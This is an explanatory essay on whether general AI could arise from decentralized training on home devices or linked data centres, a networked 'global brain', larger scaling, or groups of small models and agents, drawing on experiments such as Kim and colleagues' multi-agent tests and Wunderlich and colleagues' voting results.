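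Decentralized runs from 2026 do not show the gap closing. Covenant-72B, which Lidin and colleagues called the largest decentralized pre-training run to date, used about a thousandth of Grok 4's computation. But Grok 4 was eight months old by March 2026. If the computation used in frontier runs kept growing fivefold a year, the largest run that month would have used about three times as much as Grok 4, and about 3,000 times as much as Covenant-72B. Pluralis-8B, which relied much more on consumer graphics cards, used less than a fifteen-thousandth of Grok 4's computation.

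Covenant-72B also used only eight times as much computation as INTELLECT-1, which came out about 16 months earlier. That is growth of roughly fivefold a year, the same as at the frontier. Two runs are too few to establish a new trend, but they don't suggest that 20-fold growth is continuing.

Researchers disagree about what holds decentralized training back. Ege Erdil of Epoch AI considers the internet too slow and unreliable for frontier runs. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, he calls training a frontier model on a network of ordinary computers almost impossible. Epoch AI was more optimistic about the technology in a later analysis, estimating that INTELLECT-1's connections could have supported a model eight times as large if the nodes had sent their changes in 4 bits and left out the smaller ones. A model that size needs eight times as much text,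 so its training would take 64 times as much computation. Better scheduling might allow another fourfold increase.

Together these improvements would bring a run to about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a thirtieth of Grok 4's total. Nobody has tested all of them together at that scale. Even if they work, somebody has to supply the chips, which Epoch AI considers the harder problem. The companies with the most chips can build data centres that use them more efficiently, so they have no reason to train over the ordinary internet. Kryś and colleagues point out that these companies can also copy any method a decentralized project invents.

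A decentralized network would produce better models each year even if its training runs were always a thousandth the size of the frontier's, because hardware gets cheaper and training methods get more efficient for everyone. Epoch AI thinks such projects may not trail very far behind, and that they could give the public larger models to download than it would otherwise have.

### One company with many data centres

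News reports sometimes use "decentralised training" to describe a different arrangement, where one company links several of its own data centres. Kryś and colleagues propose calling this "distributed training" and keeping "decentralised" for networks of computers that a community contributes without a central coordinator. Frontier developers already use distributed training. GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 were each trained in more than one data centre, though the companies have not said how far apart the sites were.

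Companies spread training runs over several sites mainly because few places can supply enough electricity for one enormous site. Epoch AI worked out how a company could spread a 10-gigawatt training run over 23 sites in the eastern United States, each near a gas power plant with 300 to 800 megawatts to spare. The sites would hold about 3.7 million chips and could complete a run 100 times as large as Grok 4's in about 100 days.

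The chips would need about 4.8 seconds to process each batch of text, after which all the sites would have to average their gradients. Epoch AI limited the averaging to a quarter of a second so that it would add at most five days to the run. Distance adds little delay, since a signal takes only 24 milliseconds to travel through the 4,800 kilometres of fibre. But the hypothetical model has 72 trillion parameters, and sending its gradients that quickly requires 6 petabits per second between neighbouring sites, which is 100 million times the typical home upload speed.

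The company could afford such connections. Epoch AI estimates that the fibre and switches would cost about $410 million, less than 1 per cent of the $90 billion needed to build the data centres. Microsoft has signed deals worth more than $10 billion with fibre companies to connect its data centres, according to an industry analyst quoted in Transformer. Volunteers could not afford the same connections, because each would need a private cable that cost far more than their computer.

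Linked data centres are therefore evidence that distance alone does not prevent large training runs, but we can learn almost nothing from them about phones and home computers. They are also still large buildings owned by a few known companies. Rules that rely on data centres being large and visible would work less well on a network of home computers.

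## Would general intelligence arise from connecting devices or small models?

Even if millions of phones and home computers pooled their computing power, something would still have to turn that power into intelligence. Some people expect connection itself to do this, so that the internet might one day "wake up". Others expect general intelligence to come from a single model trained at a large enough scale, wherever its chips are, or from many modest models working together. The claim about connection has the least evidence.

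### The internet as a global brain

The term "global brain" usually covers people as well as machines. In *Conceptions of a Global Brain*, Heylighen uses it for the network of all the people on the planet and their computers, stored knowledge and communication links. He says the physicist Peter Russell introduced the term in 1982. P2P Foundation's *Global Brain* quotes Heylighen comparing the links between web pages to synapses, which would make the web a kind of associative memory for society.

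Mayer-Kress and Barczys (1995), in *The Global Brain as an Emergent Structure from the Worldwide Computing Network*, made a numerical argument that a worldwide computer network could become a brain. As Heylighen summarises it, a complex system tends to reorganise itself once it has enough parts and they communicate quickly and intensively enough. Physicists call such a change, like the freezing of water, a phase transition. The brain has about 10 billion neurons, and the internet was starting to connect a world population that would soon reach almost 10 billion, so on this argument a new level of organisation should emerge.

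Heylighen calls this a coarse analogy and objects that the brain has closer to 100 billion neurons. The objection to the count is a little unfair, because Mayer-Kress and Barczys gave 10 billion as the number in the cortex, where the current estimate is 16 billion. But a better count would not fix the argument, because having a particular number of parts is not enough to make a brain. Five V100 chips contain more transistors than a brain has neurons, yet nobody expects connecting them to produce a mind.

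Heylighen's more serious objection is that the argument doesn't explain how or why a new level of organisation would emerge. Neurons became useful through evolution and learning as well as connection. Evolution kept the brain layouts that helped animals survive, and learning changes the synapses in each brain in response to the animal's experience. Routers direct internet traffic by looking up the address on each packet of data in a table and passing the packet on. They update their tables when a link fails, but only to keep packets arriving. If a packet contains a mistaken proof, no router changes in a way that would make the next proof better. Training a neural network does make such changes, by using each error to adjust the parameters that contributed to it.

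In 1996 Heylighen and his student Johan Bollen proposed a way for the web to learn. If many readers go from one page to a second and then to a third, the web would strengthen those links and eventually add a direct link from the first page to the third, much as synapses strengthen with use. This partly answers the objection, but it relies on an added learning rule, which implies that connection alone is not enough. The web would also learn only which pages people want next, and the readers would still do most of the thinking.

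The same problem affects the whole idea. A network that includes eight billion people already contains eight billion general intelligences, so its achievements are weak evidence of what the devices could do without them. Heylighen adds that evolution has rarely merged competing individuals into one organism, because members who take without contributing can exploit the rest. Mayer-Kress and Barczys admitted that their analogy was imperfect but thought it might still produce new insights. The AI researcher Mark Humphrys called such comparisons "vague and unconvincing analogies", according to Explain that Stuff's *The Internet and the brain*.

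### One model trained at greater scale

The case for scale rests on measurements. During training, a language model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next token. Researchers have found that the loss falls smoothly as they increase the number of parameters, the amount of text or the total computation. These relationships, called scaling laws, take roughly this form:

loss = a × C^(−b)

C is the training computation in FLOP, and a and b are constants that researchers fit to their results. If b is 0.05, ten times as much computation reduces the loss by about 11 per cent, and halving the loss takes about a million times as much. Each further improvement therefore takes far more computation than the last, but developers can use the formula to predict the result of a large run from several small ones.

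Scaling laws also help developers decide how to spend a fixed amount of computation. Kaplan and colleagues concluded in 2020 that it could be best to train a larger model on relatively little text. *Scaling Laws, Tabular Data and Actuarial Ratemaking Models* (2026) sums up this view with their phrase "big models may be more important than big data." The Chinchilla study of 2022 favoured using more text. *Neurograf v1* (2026) reports a newer measurement on five models trained mainly for Romanian. The smaller models did best at small budgets because they could process more text for the same computation, and the larger models overtook them as the budget grew. The twenty budgets came from only five training runs, so they are not independent tests.

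The formula has no term for the chips' location. A gradient has the same value whether a chip calculates it in a data centre or in a home. Location matters only because it affects cost and efficiency. If 10,000 scattered nodes are a sixth as efficient as a data centre, as in Epoch AI's rough extrapolation, and b is 0.05, their loss will be about 9 per cent higher unless they do six times the work. So a network of home computers could train a general-purpose model this way only if a data centre could do it with the same effective computation.

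### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

A lower loss means better predictions, but people care about what a model can do. In 2022, Wei and colleagues argued that some abilities appear suddenly as models grow. They called an ability emergent if "it is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models" (quoted in *Emergence*, 2025). Models score no better than chance on such a task until they reach a certain size, and then do much better.

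Wei and colleagues documented more than 100 of these abilities, according to *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025). One was arithmetic learned from a few examples in the prompt, which appeared at about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP in a model with 13 billion parameters. If abilities can appear without warning, general intelligence might too, and someone who keeps enlarging a model might come across it. The decentralized training of Covenant-72B used about twenty times the computation at which arithmetic appeared.

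In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues replied that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the tests. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes their main point, which is that all-or-nothing scores can jump while the underlying loss improves smoothly. Suppose a sum has a ten-digit answer, and the model gets credit only if every digit is right:

| Chance that each digit is right | Chance that all ten are right |
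|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

As accuracy per digit rises from 50 to 70 per cent, the model improves a great deal but still appears unable to add, while from 80 to 95 per cent it seems to acquire arithmetic all at once. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the general form of this effect. If a model has a continuous score Z and passes a test only when Z exceeds a threshold τ, the benchmark measures the probability that Z > τ, which can rise sharply even when Z changes gradually.

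The choice of metric may not explain every jump. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes work by Du and colleagues, who compared models by their loss instead of their size. They found that some abilities appeared only below a certain loss, and that this threshold remained when they used continuous scores. They therefore proposed defining emergent abilities by the loss at which they appear. By that definition, a small model can have such an ability if training lowers its loss enough. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports abrupt changes in miniature models, which suggests that these changes don't require a large model.

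Another explanation, from Lu and colleagues, is that the supposedly emergent abilities come from a combination of memory, knowledge of language and in-context learning, which is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) mentions a further factor, that larger models benefit more from training to follow instructions. These explanations make the abilities less mysterious but no less useful. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends checking whether a jump still appears when the metric, prompt and set of questions change, and whether researchers can find a mechanism inside the model that causes it.

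This dispute is mostly about whether anyone could have predicted the new abilities. Both sides accept that larger models can do things smaller ones can't, and the jump matters to an accountant who needs all ten digits to be correct, whatever its cause. But a scaling law predicts only the loss, not which abilities come with it or whether they will ever include everything a person can do. For example, scale alone seems unlikely to fix GPT-5's inability to store new long-term memories, because a larger model of the same kind would still have fixed parameters after training.

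### What a vote can add

Many small models could be more capable together than any of them is alone, and voting is the simplest way to combine them. Suppose 101 voters answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each is right 60 per cent of the time. The chance that the majority is right is the sum of the chances that exactly 51 voters are right, exactly 52, and so on up to 101:

P = Σ C(101, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹⁰¹⁻ᵏ, for k from 51 to 101, ≈ 0.98

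C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters from 101. A majority of three such voters would be right only about 65 per cent of the time, because all three are right 21.6 per cent of the time and exactly two are right 43.2 per cent. The French mathematician Condorcet described this effect in 1785. Adding voters makes the majority less accurate if each voter is wrong more often than right. If each of the 101 voters is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 2 per cent of the time.

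The gain depends on the voters making different mistakes. Suppose all 101 share a false belief that makes them wrong on the same 30 per cent of questions. On the rest, they answer independently and each is right 86 per cent of the time. Each voter is still right 60 per cent of the time overall, but the majority is now right only 70 per cent of the time, because adding votes cannot correct a mistake that all the voters make.

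Repeated answers from one language model are much more like the votes of people who share a false belief than like independent votes. In *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 70B a thousand multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro. One answer per question scored 64.3 per cent, and a vote among ten answers scored 68.7 per cent. If the errors had been independent, ten votes would have scored at least 82 per cent. The gains levelled off at around ten votes. Using different models would help if they made different mistakes, but models trained on much the same text, or on the outputs of the same larger model, may make many of the same mistakes.

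Voting also can't supply an ability that no voter has. For example, a task might require reading a Polish document and solving an equation in it. If one model can read Polish but can't solve the equation, and another can solve the equation but can't read Polish, neither gets the answer, so voting doesn't help. If the first translates the document for the second, and each does its part correctly 90 per cent of the time, they succeed 81 per cent of the time. But errors accumulate when models divide the work this way, so a task with ten such steps would succeed only 35 per cent of the time unless someone caught the mistakes along the way.

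### The patchwork hypothesis

In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose that the first artificial general intelligence may be a group of agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps and often use tools such as a search engine. None of the agents would be generally intelligent, but they would have different skills and pass each task to whichever agent could do it best. The paper calls this the patchwork AGI hypothesis.

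Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a group of agents that can produce a financial report none of them could produce alone. An orchestrator, the agent that plans the work, asks a second agent to search for news and company filings. A third extracts figures such as revenue from the filings, and a fourth writes and runs code to analyse the trends. The orchestrator then combines the results.

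The example is less convincing than it looks because the agents differ mainly in their tools. One agent with search, a document reader and a programming environment might be able to write the whole report. The hypothesis is more interesting when the agents are trained differently, or when the work is too large for one agent's context window (the amount of text a model can consider at once).

Tomašev and colleagues also make an economic argument. The most capable models are too expensive for most tasks, so businesses often choose cheaper ones that are good enough. This creates demand for specialised agents and for systems that send each job to the right one. Shared communication standards, such as the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent, make it easier for agents from different companies to find and use each other. A better orchestrator could suddenly improve the whole network without any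 change to the individual agents. General ability might also build up slowly, with no clear point at which it arrives.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest recognising a patchwork AGI by whether the network routinely solves tasks that none of its members can solve, across a wide enough range of subjects. A network that included people would still count as AGI in a weaker sense if the agents set the goals and hired people only for narrow jobs. This proposal is more careful than the global brain because it explains what the parts do and how they cooperate. But *Distributional AGI Safety* mainly argues for preparing safety measures, and it doesn't test whether groups of agents become more general.

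### Where groups of agents helped and where they did worse

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran one of the largest tests of whether groups beat single agents. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and compared one agent with four kinds of group:

- In an independent group, the agents work separately, and a program joins their results without comparing them.
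- In a centralised group, an orchestrator assigns the work and checks the results.
- In a decentralised group, the agents debate with one another until they agree.
- A hybrid group has an orchestrator but also lets agents exchange some messages directly.

The researchers tested these designs on six benchmarks, in 260 combinations of model, design and benchmark. Every design had the same tools and instructions. The table shows the average percentage of tasks completed. Some of the lowest scores were calculated from rounded differences.

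| Benchmark | One agent | Best group | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35 | 63 (centralised) | 55 (independent) |
| Web research | 32 | 35 (decentralised) | 21 (independent) |
| Office tasks | 63 | 66 (decentralised) | 56 (independent) |
| Software repairs | 52 | 51 (hybrid) | 44 (independent) |
| Command-line tasks | 34 | 35 (independent) | 28 (centralised) |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57 | 35 (hybrid) | 17 (independent) |

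Centralised groups scored 80.8 per cent higher than the single agent in financial analysis, while independent groups scored 70 per cent lower in Minecraft. On average, across all benchmarks and designs, using a group lowered the score by 0.3 per cent.

The records of individual attempts help explain the difference. In the financial tasks, a single agent made one search after another and often covered too little. A group could split the research, with one agent covering news and regulation, another company filings and a third business operations, and then combine their findings. In Minecraft, a single agent could craft a wall in three steps by looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting the item. A group assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. Only the third agent's work was necessary, and the messages between them used tokens that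 could have gone into planning.

Kim and colleagues also found that groups tended to stop helping once a single agent could complete about 45 per cent of the tasks, because there were fewer failures left to correct. This threshold is at best a rough guide, since decentralised groups did slightly better than a single agent on office tasks, where the single agent already completed 63 per cent, and centralised groups did worse on command-line tasks, where it completed only 34 per cent. Still, the finding suggests that a patchwork would help most with work that its members usually fail at, which is where Tomašev and colleagues need it to help.

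It isn't clear how equal the comparison was. Kim and colleagues say they matched the total number of reasoning tokens, but they also put the groups' token budgets at 1.6 to 6.2 times a single agent's. If the groups did use more, some of their gain on financial tasks came from extra computation, and their losses on other tasks look even worse. For software repairs and command-line tasks, each combination had only 20 test cases, so small differences there mean little.

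Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a group's intelligence may grow with the number of agents and how much they interact, given enough computing power. Kim and colleagues tried groups of up to nine. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, performance was best at seven agents and then declined, and decentralised groups of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro peaked earlier. They also fitted a formula for the total number of turns (rounds of reasoning and response) taken by n agents:

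turns = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

The formula gives about 157 turns for ten agents, while one agent took 7.2 on average. With a fixed budget, each agent in a large group therefore has little left for its own reasoning. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports a similar pattern in web development, where token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents and rose beyond that. Neither result rules out a useful network of thousands of agents, since most of them would not need to communicate with each other. But someone would have to design that network, because adding more agents to the groups in these tests would not produce it.

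### Small models against one large model

The agents in Kim's experiments included some of the strongest models of 2025, running in data centres. Small devices would have to run weaker models, so it matters whether several weaker models can match a large one using the same amount of computation.

Splitting reasoning among several agents can make results slightly worse, even when every agent uses the same model. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared one agent with five group designs on questions that require several facts in sequence. Each had the same number of thinking tokens, the text a model writes while working towards an answer. With 500 tokens, the single agent averaged 39.0 per cent across four models and two sets of questions, and the best group design averaged 38.0. With 100 tokens, the best groups led 37.0 to 29.0,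 but Tran and Kiela say the models did hardly any useful reasoning with so few.

There was an exception at a budget of 500 tokens, where Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly answered 60 per cent of one set of questions when working alone and 66 per cent in two of the group designs. Tran and Kiela found that Gemini did not reliably use the budget they requested, and that groups produced more visible reasoning under the same nominal limit. The groups may therefore have scored higher because they did more reasoning.

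They explain the single agent's advantage with a theorem called the data processing inequality:

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

Y is the correct answer, C is everything the single agent has read and worked out, and M is the messages agents pass to each other. I measures how much one of these reveals about another. Agents write their messages from C, so the messages can leave out information about the answer but can't add any. In practice, a model may overlook important details in a long or confusing text, and a group that filters the text first can then do as well as the single agent.

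The theorem assumes that one agent can hold all of C, which may be impossible on a phone. It also concerns information, not the work needed to use it. A maths problem contains all the information needed to determine its answer, but a message containing the solution still helps a lot.

Wunderlich and colleagues compared groups of small models with a single large one. They had copies of Llama 3.1 8B vote, debate, revise their own answers or work as a mixture of agents, in which several copies propose answers, further layers of copies read and improve them, and a final model combines the results. None of these methods reached 53 per cent on MMLU-Pro, while the 70-billion-parameter model scored 64.3 per cent with a single answer per question. Some of the groups also used more computation than the large model.

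The researchers then gave different jobs to the two sizes of model, in a mixture with five models and four layers:

| Models that propose answers | Model that writes the final answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 8B | 8B | 51.2% |
| 8B | 70B | 52.9% |
| 70B | 8B | 69.6% |
| 70B | 70B | 71.4% |

A strong model at the end could do little with weak proposals. This suggests that having millions of phones propose ideas and one data centre sort through them would work poorly, at least for questions like these.

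Wunderlich and colleagues cite earlier studies, however, in which small models with voting beat larger ones for the same number of FLOP. They suggest that the result depends on how strong the models are, and that storing parameters in 4 bits may have harmed their 8-billion-parameter model more than the larger one. Unlike most earlier studies, theirs also counted the time needed to read parameters from memory. They did not test models trained for long reasoning.

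The type of task matters too. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) reports that well-organised small models matched or outperformed larger single agents on GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants that use tools. The orchestrator's ability mattered most in that study. This seems to conflict with Wunderlich's table, but a good orchestrator plans the work before the small models begin, whereas the final model in a mixture receives only their output.

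Programming is another favourable case. In *Improving Code Generation via Small Language Model-as-a-judge* (2026), one small model wrote several versions of a program and another chose between them. The pair beat a larger model in most cases. Producing ten versions took 10 to 26 seconds on an RTX 3090 gaming card, while the larger models took 3 to 9 seconds per program on the hardware used for them. A second card would shorten the wait, because the pair can write and judge many versions at the same time.

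How well pooling compares with a single model also depends on what researchers hold equal. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) reports a test that pooled the predictions of two models with about 300 million parameters each. The pair beat a 750-million-parameter model trained on the same amount of text, though neither did so alone. The pair did about as well as a 600-million-parameter model that was trained on more text, with nearly the same total training computation as the pair. The test used models saved partway through training, so it can't show which approach is better at its best.

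People can also merge models that they trained separately. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) examines systems with up to 32 contributed models. Some methods combine these into one model with 5.32 billion parameters, which uses about 1/76 as much computation per question as Llama 3.1 405B. Contributors could train their models without a fast connection, which would suit small devices much better than synchronising one large model. But the merged model uses less computation because it is smaller, so the reduction doesn't show that it learned anything useful from its contributors.

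A large model may not fit on any one small device, so equal computation isn't the only fair basis for comparison. Suppose ten people have top phones that can each lend 4 to 5 gigabytes of memory. At 4 bits per parameter, each phone could run its own copy of Llama 3.1 8B at up to 20 tokens per second, and the copies could vote or debate. In Wunderlich's tests, groups like that stayed below 53 per cent. The ten phones could instead split one copy of the 70-billion-parameter model and expect about 64 per cent. But with a delay of 50 milliseconds per message, they would produce only about one token per second, so a 500-token answer would take more than eight minutes.
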